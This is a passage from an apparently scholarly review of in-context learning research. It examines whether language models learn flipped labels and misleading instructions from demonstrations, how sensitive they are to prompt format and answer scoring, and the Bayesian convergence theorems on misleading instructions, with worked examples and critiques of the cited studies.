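Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found a similar pull with correct labels. Their models named the emotions in tweets and Reddit comments, where a text can have several emotions or none and annotators often disagree. To estimate how a model would answer from its prior alone, they gave it demonstrations with labels taken from unrelated texts. They then gave it demonstrations with the correct labels and checked whether its new answers were closer to the annotators' labels or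 to its earlier answers.

GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 were closer to their earlier answers, while some smaller models were closer to the annotators. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from correct labels. On the tweets, it stayed closer to its prior than to the annotators even with 85 demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the query. Its score nearly doubled when the demonstrations carried labels that matched its prior and the researchers scored it against that prior, so it could do the task consistently, though not in the way the annotators did.

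Part of this gap is expected, because two sets of answers from one model share that model's tendencies, while human annotations contain noise no model could predict. Subjective labels are also weak evidence, so we would expect slow progress under task inference too. But similarity to the prior did not generally decline as demonstrations were added, which fits the recognition view better.

### Flipped labels in eight small models

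Krishna Kumar's *Semantic Anchors* states the view most directly for flipped labels. Its title refers to the idea that pretraining fixes what label words mean. The study tests eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight data sets: two of film reviews, two of textual entailment, two of paraphrases, and one each of hate speech and news topics. Each prompt had one, two, four or eight demonstrations, with either natural or flipped labels.

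The paper's main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition, but under Krishna Kumar's formal definition, no answer can count towards that rate. The introduction describes the metric differently, as a count of answers that are correct under the flipped mapping. That count would have been a sensible measure, and it is above zero.

The evidence is how often models' answers agree with the demonstrated labels. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 90.4% with no demonstrations and 92.5% with eight correctly labeled ones. When the labels in the eight demonstrations were flipped, its answers agreed with them 52.6% of the time, about what guessing would give. The agreement rates for all eight models can be calculated from the published accuracies because there are only two labels, so any usable answer that doesn't match the true label matches the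 flipped one.

| Agreement with flipped labels on SST-2 | 1 demonstration | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B (base) | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.4% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.9% | 28.3% | 32.0% | 44.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12.7% | 13.0% | 19.3% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 16.0% | 20.8% | 26.5% | 33.1% |
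| Gemma-3-4B | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 37.0% |

None of these models had clearly adopted the flipped rule after eight demonstrations. But each model's answers matched it most often at eight, where the study stopped, and for several the match rate was still rising quickly. A rate near 50% can mean that a model is answering at random or that it is partway through changing its answers, and the averages don't distinguish the two. The paper's conclusion that prompts of this kind can't override label meanings is therefore too strong, even for these models. Separate experiments with larger models and hundreds of demonstrations provide evidence about what happens beyond eight.

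With eight demonstrations, the highest agreement with flipped labels on any two-label task was 65.4%, by the base LLaMA model on hate speech. With natural demonstrations, the same model reached 75.2% accuracy on that task. It also followed flipped labels more often than its instruction-tuned version on both sets of film reviews. This suggests that instruction tuning may make the usual meanings of labels harder to override, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

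The anchor view fits the results better on tasks with more than two labels. For these tasks, Krishna Kumar replaced each label with the next in a cycle, so "world" news became "sports", "sports" became "business", and so on. On news topics, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the demonstrated one 20.8%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. More than a third of its answers fitted neither rule. The demonstrations made the model less likely to give the true labels but did not teach it the new rule. However, a cycle is harder to work out than a swap, and eight examples may not show every step of it clearly.

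The best evidence for recognition comes from QQP, a paraphrase dataset. With no demonstrations, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 40.6% of the sentence pairs correctly. Eight demonstrations with consistently wrong labels raised that to 71.6%, not far below the 78.4% it reached with correct labels. The model apparently identified the task from the examples, then mostly classified the pairs as it normally would.

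The paper also argues that natural demonstrations only refine the zero-shot classifier, because most correct answers match the model's zero-shot answers. On SST-2, 86.4% of the answers were both correct and unchanged. But any two classifiers with accuracies of 90.4% and 92.5% must both be right on at least 82.9% of the reviews, even if they work in completely different ways. On QQP, the model kept its zero-shot answer only 34.9% of the time, which doesn't look like refinement.

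The flipped-label prompts also had a confound because they still included the instruction "Classify the sentiment of the following review as POS or NEG". The demonstrations therefore had to overcome both the ordinary meaning of the labels and an explicit request to use it. A model that kept giving the true labels might have been unable to learn the flipped rule, or it might have been following the instruction. Researchers would need to repeat the flipped-label test with a neutral instruction, or none, to distinguish between these explanations.

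### Small models that picked up flipped labels

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found a more favourable result with even smaller models. They tested seven models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 16 classification data sets. Three were transformers, which have access to every earlier token, two were state-space models, which compress earlier text into a running summary, and two were hybrids of the two designs. In each data set, they replaced each correct answer with a wrong one, always making the same substitution, and scored the models on the flipped answers.

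All seven models improved, by 5.5 to 9.2 points each. Their average macro-F1 scores were between 34 and 39 without demonstrations and between 41 and 47 with 32 demonstrations. These gains are modest, but they came from models near the bottom of Krishna Kumar's size range and appeared in all three designs.

These models may have had little to override. Without demonstrations, six of the seven already matched the flipped labels better than the true ones. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, scored 38.5 on the flipped labels and 27.7 on the true ones. A model that can't do the ordinary task has little preference for demonstrations to override. Most of Krishna Kumar's models could already classify SST-2 reviews well without examples, so that study was a much harder test. The two studies are compatible if small models can learn a new pairing when their prior is weak, but need more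 than eight examples when it is strong.

### From retrieving a task to learning one

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, offer a theory in which recognition and learning are two stages of one Bayesian calculation. They assume that pretraining tasks come in clusters. Each task is a linear function, y = w · x plus noise, and each cluster m has a centre w_m around which its tasks are spread. After N demonstrations of a rule w*, the ideal prediction is

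ŷ = x_query · Σ_m π̃_m w̃_m

where π̃_m is the updated weight on cluster m and w̃_m is its updated centre.

The demonstrations change both the cluster weights and the cluster centres, but at different speeds. When the clusters are tight, the weights change first, and the prediction jumps towards the known cluster that fits best, which Lin and Lee call task retrieval. The centres move more slowly towards the demonstrated rule. Once that movement dominates, the model is learning the task and its prior has little effect.

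A simplified case shows how this applies to flipped labels. Suppose there is one cluster, with its centre at w = 1, the demonstrations follow the opposite rule, w* = −1, and every input is 1 or −1. The updated centre is then

w̃ = (1 − Nδ) / (1 + Nδ)

where δ is the spread of tasks within the cluster divided by the noise in the labels (both as variances). Take an invented value of 0.05 for δ. After 8 demonstrations w̃ is 0.43, so the prediction still has its original sign. It reaches zero at 20 demonstrations, −0.5 at 60 and −0.9 at 380. An experimenter who stopped at eight would see a prior that had weakened but not given way, much as in most rows of the SST-2 table.

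The theory also explains why a few demonstrations can be worse than none. GPT-3's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Xie and colleagues attributed a similar dip to the unfamiliar layout. Lin and Lee suggest instead that a few examples can retrieve the wrong task. They gave GPT-3.5 an English question about the colour of an apple, its Korean translation, and then an English question about bananas. The task was translation, but the question led the model to answer, in Korean, that bananas are yellow.

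Their experiment with GPT-4 is close to the minus-sign prompt. The demonstrations showed a systematically biased version of addition, and Lin and Lee counted how often the answers were wrong under each rule. Turned round, their error rates give the share of answers that fit:

| Demonstrations | Ordinary addition | Biased addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
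| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

The first two demonstrations pushed GPT-4 towards ordinary addition, although neither was an example of it. By the eighth, most answers followed the biased rule. The low score with no demonstrations suggests that the template alone didn't point firmly to addition, and that GPT-4 initially favoured addition largely because of the examples.

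Lin and Lee also extended Min and colleagues' random-label experiment beyond 32 demonstrations, using models with longer context windows. Error rates eventually rose, as the theory predicts for a model that starts to fit the labels in the prompt. The original finding therefore seems to hold only for fairly short prompts.

Under this theory, much of the recognition view holds for small N, but recognition gives way to learning as N grows. This is possible because each cluster is a bell curve, so every linear rule has some prior probability, however small. On Krishna Kumar's account of anchors, this in effect doesn't hold for label words. Lin and Lee's proofs don't settle the disagreement, because they cover only an ideal predictor, linear functions and demonstrations without noise. The biased sums show a real model switching from recognition to learning, but in arithmetic, where an output such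 as "13" doesn't carry the kind of meaning that "positive" does.

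## The view that models respond to a template's surface more than its meaning

In task inference, a minus sign counts as evidence for subtraction because of what it means. The recognition view also depends on meaning, since it holds that label words keep the sense they had in pretraining. Webson and Pavlick questioned whether an instruction's meaning makes much difference to a model.

### Five kinds of template for one task

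Their main task was textual entailment, which means deciding, yes or no, whether one sentence follows from another. In one pair, the first sentence says that nobody has yet found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the second says, in almost the same words, that somebody has. The right answer is "no".

Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates in five classes, and finished writing them before the main tests to avoid cherry-picking. In these examples, A is the first sentence and B the second.

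| Class | Example | Answer for the Iraq pair if the model obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | A Are we justified in saying that "B"? | No |
| Moderately misleading | A Are there lots of similar words in "B"? | Yes |
| Extremely misleading | A Is this a sports news? B | No |
| Irrelevant | A Inflections are annoying and thank god that Middle English got rid of most of them. B | None |
| Null | A B | None |

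A model that answered the question about sports would get this pair right by accident, so a single correct answer doesn't show which task the model did.

The tests covered models from 235 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, with "yes" and "no" as the label words. Once the models had some examples, irrelevant templates worked as well as instructive ones in every case.

Misleading templates had no consistent effect. Two versions of T0, a model trained on hundreds of written prompts, did better with moderately misleading templates than with extremely misleading ones, while the reverse was true for ALBERT, the smallest model. Webson and Pavlick write that every model did significantly worse on at least one misleading class, but their statistical tests show no such difference for GPT-3 or for a 770-million-parameter T5 model. Only the null templates made a difference for GPT-3, lowering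 its accuracy to below 50%.

Most of these results aren't about in-context learning, because Webson and Pavlick used the examples to update the smaller models' weights. A model trained this way can learn to ignore the question about sports, which is the same every time and never helps predict the answer. Only GPT-3 received the examples (16 of them) in its prompt, with its weights unchanged.

With no demonstrations, GPT-3 scored barely above chance whatever the template, so there is little sign that the misleading instructions had steered it towards another task. The fact that it did entailment under an instruction about something else is therefore weak evidence that the demonstrations overrode the instruction.

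Sixteen demonstrations may also be too many to reveal a difference. In the invented 64-to-1 example, the probability of the right task after 16 demonstrations is 99.9% with the misleading template and 99.998% with a neutral one. An ideal predictor that used the instruction would therefore look the same as a model that ignored it. A test with three demonstrations could have distinguished them, because the two templates still lead to very different probabilities at that point.

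Prompts with no examples give better evidence that models are indifferent to a template's meaning. T0++, the T0 model with the broadest training, scored 78% on entailment when the question in the template was whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. Meaning still had some effect, since T0++ without examples did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other class.

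### Label words and the text in between

The choice of label words mattered more than the instruction. After 32 training examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered ALBERT's median accuracy by 22 points. The 3-billion-parameter T0 learned faster when the template asked whether the paragraph starts with "the" and the labels were "yes" and "no" than when the template gave a proper instruction and the labels were "cat" and "dog".

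Part of this is sensitivity to meaning, since "no" is a strange word for "this follows". But the models also learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", a gap that took 256 examples to close and is harder to attribute to meaning. These comparisons all come from models trained by weight updates, so they are weak evidence about prompts.

The poor results with null templates show that the models weren't simply ignoring the template. Even a remark about Middle English, which doesn't describe the task, separates the two sentences. Webson and Pavlick also found that punctuation had a large effect with irrelevant templates, an effect that instructive templates seemed to suppress. The text between the two sentences may have helped mainly by marking where one ended and the other began.

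### People given the same instructions

In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) used crowdworkers to test the original paper's assumption that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions, and found it was wrong. With the Middle English remark between the sentences, people gave the right entailment answer 79% of the time, and four models 67% to 83% of the time. Apparently a sensible reader also ignores the remark and guesses the intended question.

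People and most of the models responded differently to misleading instructions. To test these instructions, Webson and colleagues picked sentence pairs for which the instructed task and entailment have opposite answers, which avoids the problem with the sports question. People mostly did the task they were told to do. T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-trained model, mostly did entailment anyway, and GPT-3.5 also leaned toward entailment.

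GPT-4 was closer to the human pattern, although its behaviour varied a lot between instructions. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, it still gave the entailment answer on all five test pairs, while the human participants never did. Webson and colleagues couldn't determine whether size, better training data or training on human feedback made GPT-4 follow instructions more closely than the other models.

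They also ran a small pilot of something like an override in people. Students answered 32 questions under one fixed instruction and learned after each whether their answer was correct for entailment. One student, whose instruction was about paraphrase, soon switched to entailment. The instruction about grammar was harder to override. One student never settled on a single task, and another eventually worked out the right one. Only eight students received this feedback, so the pilot is only weak evidence that a wrong instruction is easier to override when it is close to the right one.

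### The same content in a different layout

An instruction's layout can have a much larger effect than its meaning. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the demonstrations and their order the same and changed only separators, spacing, capital letters and the style of numbering. For instance, "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE:", or a line break might replace a pair of vertical bars.

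One study tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks, with one and with five demonstrations, and measured the spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats. Across open models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families, the median spread was 7.5 points, and on several tasks the spread exceeded 70 points. It remained substantial with larger models, instruction tuning and five demonstrations. For GPT-3.5, a search over 320 formats found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

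A spread can only grow as researchers try more formats, so the spread across ten formats is a lower bound, and spreads from different studies aren't directly comparable. How well a format worked also depended on the model. When either the 13-billion- or the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 led the other by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least two points under another.

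Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, found much the same in 21 models on four classification data sets, with two and four demonstrations. Even for the largest models, the standard deviation of accuracy was as high as 35% of the mean. That figure includes variation from using three different sets of demonstrations, so templates don't account for all of it. Accuracy still rose with model size and with the number of demonstrations, but the best templates for one model often weren't the best for another, even within the same model family. Voronov and colleagues looked for a separator or phrase that explained the bad results and found none.

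*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests the smallest change. It varies only the character that separates the demonstrations, with 30 options. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy varied by 16 to 29 points in four open models and by 46 points in GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-8B scored 52% with a line break and 34% with an ampersand. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the same four open models varied by only 2 to 10 points, so the effect depends heavily on the test.

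One explanation is that an odd separator makes it hard to tell where a demonstration ends. Su and colleagues added the separator's name to the introductory line already present in their MMLU prompts. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose from 49.7% to 63.9%, although two Llama models gained only about three points each. Qwen presumably had to use the meaning of the added words to benefit from them. A model can therefore have trouble with a template's surface and still use its meaning, which is a problem for any view that treats the two as alternatives.

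### How much of the spread comes from the marking

All of these figures depend on how researchers decide that an answer is correct, as Hua and colleagues showed with Gemma-2, one of seven models they tested on six benchmarks. When they scored it by option probabilities, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, but it hardly moved when a second model acted as judge. (They also give a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, which must be a mistake, since 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.005 can't lie more than about 0.025 apart.)

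The ranking of the models also became more stable. For four open models, the average correlation between the rankings from any two templates was 0.30 under the first method and 0.92 with the judge.

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, shows how a formatting failure can be scored as a wrong answer. The study tested four models on questions in five wrappers, one of which required a bare JSON object. Microsoft's Phi-4 began 85% of its replies to that wrapper with a code-block marker, which the scoring program couldn't read, so it scored 0.7%. Averaged over seven tasks, Phi-4's accuracy differed by 76 points between its best and worst wrappers, while a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's differed by 2.4. Across all the combinations, accuracy correlated with the share of readable answers at 0.825.

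Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, although one wrapper called for reasoning before the answer, so some replies probably ended before they reached it. An unreadable reply doesn't show that the model misunderstood the question, though it is still a failure for anyone whose software needs JSON.

This casts some doubt on the layout results. Sclar and colleagues mainly compared option probabilities, the method that inflated Gemma-2's sensitivity, and Su and colleagues appear to have done the same for their open models. For GPT-4o, Su and colleagues used a matching rule to extract the answer from written text, after an earlier rule had failed. Two of the 30 separators, the question mark and the colon, produced most of GPT-4o's 46-point range, which falls to just under 18 points without them. Those two characters may have led GPT-4o to answer wrongly, or to phrase its answers in a way the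 rule missed.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that LLM judges' scores shift with small changes to the judge's own prompt, such as the order of the marking criteria. This is less of a worry for Hua and colleagues, because their judge only had to compare an answer with a known correct one, and they found that it agreed closely with human markers.

For 73% of the questions, their human markers judged the answer either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. For the other 27%, correctness depended on the template. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48%. Average accuracy can stay almost constant while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so a small standard deviation doesn't mean that the answer to any one question is stable.

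### Newer models

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on multiple-choice questions they had altered without changing the right answer. Both models are far more recent than LLaMA-2, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost under the worst change of each kind, averaged over six benchmarks.

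| Model | Padding with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | Paraphrase | Added context | Typos and other damage to words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 9.4 |

Romanou and colleagues' conclusion that the commercial models are about as sensitive as the open ones is fair for typos, but typos damage the question and have little to do with the template. Padding is the closest of the four changes to a change of layout, and the two commercial models lost less than two points to it. GPT-5 lost more than the others to paraphrase, though it ran with minimal reasoning. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss from damaged words from 2.8 points to 2.4.

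Each figure is the worst result in its group from a single run, so chance will have inflated them somewhat. They also come from prompts without demonstrations, so they don't show how an odd separator between demonstrations would affect GPT-5 or Claude. Padding could harm the open models more when the prompt contained demonstrations, with losses of up to 27%.

Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) treats sensitivity to prompts as well documented and holds that instruction tuning leaves it largely intact, whereas Hua and colleagues think it mostly results from how answers are marked. The evidence supports a position between the two. Swings of 50 points or more seem to come mainly from weaker models, rigid marking or both, and a harmless change of layout now lowers the best models' scores by perhaps a point or two on average. But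 Hua and colleagues varied the wording of the instruction and the format of the answers, not the boundaries between demonstrations, so the separator results still need the same re-examination.

### What this means for overriding a template

If an instruction's meaning didn't affect a model's output, a misleading instruction would be harmless. A minus sign, for example, would have no more effect than a question mark. GPT-3 may have been close to this, but GPT-4 usually did the task that a misleading instruction named. Better instruction-following could therefore make a wrong instruction harder for demonstrations to override, even as it makes the model more useful in general.

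Sensitivity to layout is a separate failure that no interpretation of the instruction explains, and it should produce different mistakes. In the minus-sign prompt, an answer of −1 suggests that the model followed the sign. If the prompt is run together as `1 2 3 4 5 9 6 7`, a model might continue the count and answer 8, which fits neither addition nor subtraction. Both answers are wrong, so researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a template misled a model or confused it. They need to check whether the wrong answers follow the template's rule.

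### Spreads at five demonstrations and a theorem about many

Tong and colleagues proved that a shared instruction's influence on an ideal predictor decays exponentially once N is large enough. Sclar and colleagues used one and five demonstrations, and Voronov and colleagues used two and four. Large spreads with so few demonstrations don't contradict the theorem. In the 64-to-1 example, the minus-sign and question-mark prompts are still 78 points apart after three demonstrations, even for a perfect Bayesian.

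Layout, however, probably affects a different part of the calculation. A minus sign adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the wrong task, while a confusing separator may lower the evidence rate, because a model learns less from a demonstration when its end is unclear. Suppose the template favours neither of two tasks, and each demonstration favours the right one 2 to 1 in a clear layout but only 1.1 to 1 in a confusing one. After five demonstrations, the right task has a probability of 97% in the clear layout and 62% in the confusing one, a gap of 35 points without any misleading instruction. After 50, the gap is below one point. But if a layout obscures the boundaries so much that the demonstrations carry no information, the evidence rate is zero and adding more won't help.

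The theorem also limits only how much probabilities change, and even a small change can alter the answer. If a model gives one answer 51% and another 49%, a template that moves two points from the first to the second reverses the answer. Hard questions probably produce many near-ties like this, which may be why so many answers on GPQA changed.

One result is harder to dismiss as an effect of having few demonstrations. Su and colleagues used Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions in 77 categories, and replaced the category names with codes such as "class_00", which a model could learn only from the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy could range from 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the demonstrations, and the separator still mattered as the number of demonstrations rose from two to ten. Ten demonstrations in total couldn't reveal 77 codes, so an accuracy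 of 80% implies either that the test used far fewer categories or that the count is per category. If it is per category, the longest prompts held as many as 770 demonstrations, and the wrong separator still greatly reduced accuracy.

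## Whether misleading evidence builds up as fast as the examples

A minus sign copied into every line is still one choice by whoever wrote the prompt, but a prompt assembled from several places can contain many separate choices. For instance, a program that retrieves demonstrations written by different annotators may attach a different instruction to each one. If all those instructions are wrong, each new demonstration adds new evidence both for and against the right task, so adding more might not help.

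### Six ways to attach an instruction

In their original paper, Tong and colleagues sort prompts into six formats. The examples below all show addition.

| Format | Example | Covered by the exponential bound? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One correct instruction | Add the two numbers. 1, 2 → 3; 4, 5 → 9; 6, 7 → ? | Yes |
| 2. One wrong instruction, or none | Subtract the two numbers. 1, 2 → 3; 4, 5 → 9; 6, 7 → ? | Yes |
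| 3. A correct instruction copied into every line | 1 + 2 → 3; 4 + 5 → 9; 6 + 7 → ? | Yes |
| 4. A wrong instruction copied into every line | 1 − 2 → 3; 4 − 5 → 9; 6 − 7 → ? | Yes |
| 5. A different correct instruction in each line | 1 + 2 → 3; sum(4, 5) → 9; 6 plus 7 → ? | Yes |
| 6. A different wrong instruction in each line | 1 − 2 → 3; product(4, 5) → 9; 6 mod 7 → ? | No |

A shared instruction adds a fixed amount to a rival task's log-odds, which the demonstrations eventually outweigh. When the instructions vary, the fixed amount becomes a sum:

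log [p(i₁ | t) / p(i₁ | t*)] + … + log [p(i_N | t) / p(i_N | t*)]

Here i₁ is the instruction attached to the first demonstration, and so on. Correct instructions make every term negative, so the sum favours the true task, but wrong instructions can make the sum grow in favour of a rival task. The sum has one term per demonstration, so it may grow as fast as the evidence the demonstrations provide.

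### A bound built from polynomials

Tong and colleagues treat varying wrong instructions separately in Theorem 4.7, "Failure of Convergence of Posterior Predictive". The geometric proof represents each instruction as a list of d numbers, so a sequence of N instructions is a single point in a space with N·d dimensions. The inner region, a ball of radius r around the point for N copies of a correct instruction, represents the five safe formats. The outer region, a larger ball of radius R around the same point, represents prompts with varying wrong instructions.

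The proof, like the exponential bound, concerns the gap between the probabilities an ideal predictor gives when it knows the true task and when it doesn't. In the inner region, the earlier Bayesian argument bounds this gap by β(N) e^(−αN), where β(N) grows no faster than e^(2Gr√N). G comes from the paper's smoothness assumption that, under any task, the log-probability of an instruction changes by at most G per unit of distance.

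Tong and colleagues get from the inner region to the outer one by approximating the gap with Bernstein polynomials, which approximate a continuous function by weighted averages of its values on a grid. With degree n in each dimension, the error ε_n is at most of order N/√n.

A polynomial is useful here because its size in a small region limits its size in a larger one. If a polynomial of degree m stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −r to r, it can't exceed (2R/r)^m in size between −R and R. The polynomial in the proof has a total degree of n·N·d, which gives

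gap in the outer region ≤ (2R/r)^(nNd) · (β(N) e^(−αN) + ε_n) + ε_n

To keep ε_n from growing, n has to increase in proportion to N². The exponent nNd then grows like N³, and the first factor dominates the bound. With ten demonstrations (N = 10), n = 100, one number per instruction (d = 1) and an outer ball twice as wide as the inner one, that factor is 4^1000, or about 10^602. A bound this large is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

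Tong and colleagues correctly conclude that no choice of n makes the bound shrink to zero, but this doesn't show that the prediction fails to converge. An upper bound only limits how large the gap can be, and a bound of 10^602 is compatible with a gap of 0.9 or of zero. Proving that the prediction fails to converge would require a lower bound, or at least one family of prompts for which the gap stays large, and the paper has neither.

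A companion result about template sensitivity bounds how fast the prediction can change as the instructions change, and this bound also explodes. One step of the main proof already gives a far tighter bound by showing that this rate never exceeds 2G√N.

### The same question without polynomials

The polynomials are unnecessary because the smoothness assumption limits the misleading evidence in both the outer and inner regions.

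Suppose instruction n lies at a distance δ_n from the correct instruction. Compared with the correct instruction, its log-probability can be higher by at most G·δ_n under a rival task and lower by at most G·δ_n under the true task. It can therefore shift the log-odds towards the rival by at most 2G·δ_n. If the whole sequence lies within R of the centre, the squares of the N distances add up to at most R², and the distances themselves then add up to at most R√N. So

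misleading evidence ≤ 2GR√N

The correct copies at the centre favour the true task, so they add no evidence for the rival. The rival's log-odds are at most a constant plus 2GR√N − αN, which falls without limit as N grows.

With the invented values 2GR = 5 and α = 0.5, the part that depends on N is 5√N − N/2. It rises to a peak of 12.5 at 25 demonstrations, returns to zero at 100 and falls to −100 at 400. Tong and colleagues noticed the rising part in the inner region and mistakenly wrote that the bound there doesn't imply convergence, since β(N) grows. The bound does imply convergence, because √N grows more slowly than N. Under the theorem's assumptions, an ideal predictor therefore converges on the right task throughout the outer region, which is the opposite of the claim in the title.

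This doesn't make wrong instructions safe when they vary, because a ball of fixed radius is a poor model of them. If N instructions are all equally far from the correct one and the sequence stays within R of the centre, each can be off by at most R/√N, which is a tenth of R with 100 demonstrations. A fixed radius therefore requires each instruction to be closer to the correct one as the prompt gets longer, but a minus sign in place of a plus sign is just as wrong in a long prompt as in a short one.

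If every instruction is instead off by the same amount δ, the sequence lies at a distance of δ√N from the centre, so it eventually leaves any fixed ball. If R is ten times δ, this happens after 100 demonstrations. The cap on the misleading evidence becomes 2GδN, which grows in proportion to N, just as the evidence from the demonstrations does. The outcome then depends on which grows faster.

The geometry also doesn't separate the safe formats from the unsafe one. A sequence of N identical minus signs is δ√N from the centre too, so the original minus-sign prompt leaves the inner region as it gets longer. That prompt is safe only under the assumption that its copies count once.

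Distance is a crude measure of how misleading an instruction is. In their follow-up, Tong and colleagues gradually moved a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's numerical representation of an instruction from "Perform addition modulo 17." to "Perform subtraction modulo 17." The log-odds of the subtraction answer changed about seven times as fast per unit of distance in the middle half of the path as in the first quarter. A single constant G has to be large enough for the steepest part of the path, so a cap based on it will usually overstate the misleading evidence.

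### The revised theory

The October 2026 version of the follow-up drops the polynomial argument and replaces the distinction between correct and incorrect instructions with one between supported and unsupported instructions. An instruction is supported if pretraining ever paired it with the true task, whether or not its wording is correct. For example, a speaker of Indian English may write "revert" to mean "reply", which is correct for that speaker but unsupported if pretraining only ever paired the word with undoing something.

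Six of the seven formats in the follow-up come from combining support with placement:

| Placement | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Stated once | "Classify ticket priority" | "Revert" used to mean "reply" |
| Copied into every record | The field "task: sentiment" | A company's private label, "operation: Atlas" |
| Different in each record | Familiar paraphrases, such as "sentiment" and "tone" | Private labels from several companies, such as "triage_acme" and "route_7G" |

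The seventh is a standard template with occasional typing errors, such as "sentimnet".

These categories don't quite fit the wrong operators in the original paper. A minus sign, for instance, is probably rare with sums but still supported. But the guarantee for varying supported instructions assumes that they are drawn at random from those that accompany the true task, so it doesn't apply to a set chosen to include only wrong operators. The formulas still apply, with the ordinary log-ratio in place of the extended one that unsupported instructions need.

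For the template with typing errors, the analysis treats all the intact copies as one piece of evidence and each error as a separate piece. Error n can favour a wrong task by at most Ω_n. The prediction converges if the evidence from the demonstrations outgrows the sum of these limits. A fixed number of errors therefore only raises the number of demonstrations needed. If a fixed share ρ of the demonstrations contains errors with an average limit of Ω, the rate of decay falls from α to α − ρΩ.

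If each demonstration favours the right task 2 to 1 and each error favours the same wrong task 8 to 1, the combined evidence favours the right task as long as fewer than a third of the demonstrations contain an error. A misspelling of a familiar word would presumably favour the wrong task by much less than 8 to 1, so ordinary typing errors are unlikely to matter in a long prompt.

When every demonstration has its own unsupported instruction, every demonstration also has its own cost. For this case the follow-up proves that, for each rival task t,

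(log-odds of t) / N ≈ c_t − κ_t

for large N. Here κ_t is the evidence rate of the demonstrations against t, and c_t is the average amount by which an instruction pushes the log-odds towards t.

If c_t stays below κ_t for every rival, the probability of the right task approaches 1 exponentially fast. If there are only two tasks and c_t stays above κ_t, the probability of the *wrong* task approaches 1, and adding demonstrations makes the answer worse. The original paper lacked this proof of failure, which holds only under that condition. With more than two tasks, the probability of the right task falls to zero if c_t stays above κ_t for even one rival.

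The mathematics supports the revised claim that wrong instructions that vary remove the guarantee of success but don't guarantee failure. The follow-up's survey of related work still states that convergence "necessarily fails" for some formats. That phrase is left over from the original paper, and the new theorem contradicts it.

### Four operations and nine demonstrations

A small example shows how much depends on the way a model counts evidence. Suppose a prompt may show addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, all equally likely at the start. Each operation appears with its own symbol with probability 0.6 and with each of the other three with probability 0.133. A minus sign then favours subtraction over addition 4.5 to 1, but doesn't change the odds between addition and multiplication or division. Each demonstration favours addition 2 to 1 over each of the other operations. The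 example ignores the query's own symbol.

The table gives the probability of addition when every symbol in the demonstrations is wrong.

| Symbols in the prompt | What counts as evidence | 3 demonstrations | 9 | 18 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong symbol throughout | The symbol, once | 55% | 98.7% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Three wrong symbols, equally often | Each different symbol, once | 37% | 97.4% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
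| Three wrong symbols, equally often | Every occurrence | 37% | 65% | 91% | 99.1% |
| One wrong symbol throughout | Every occurrence | 8% | 0.07% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

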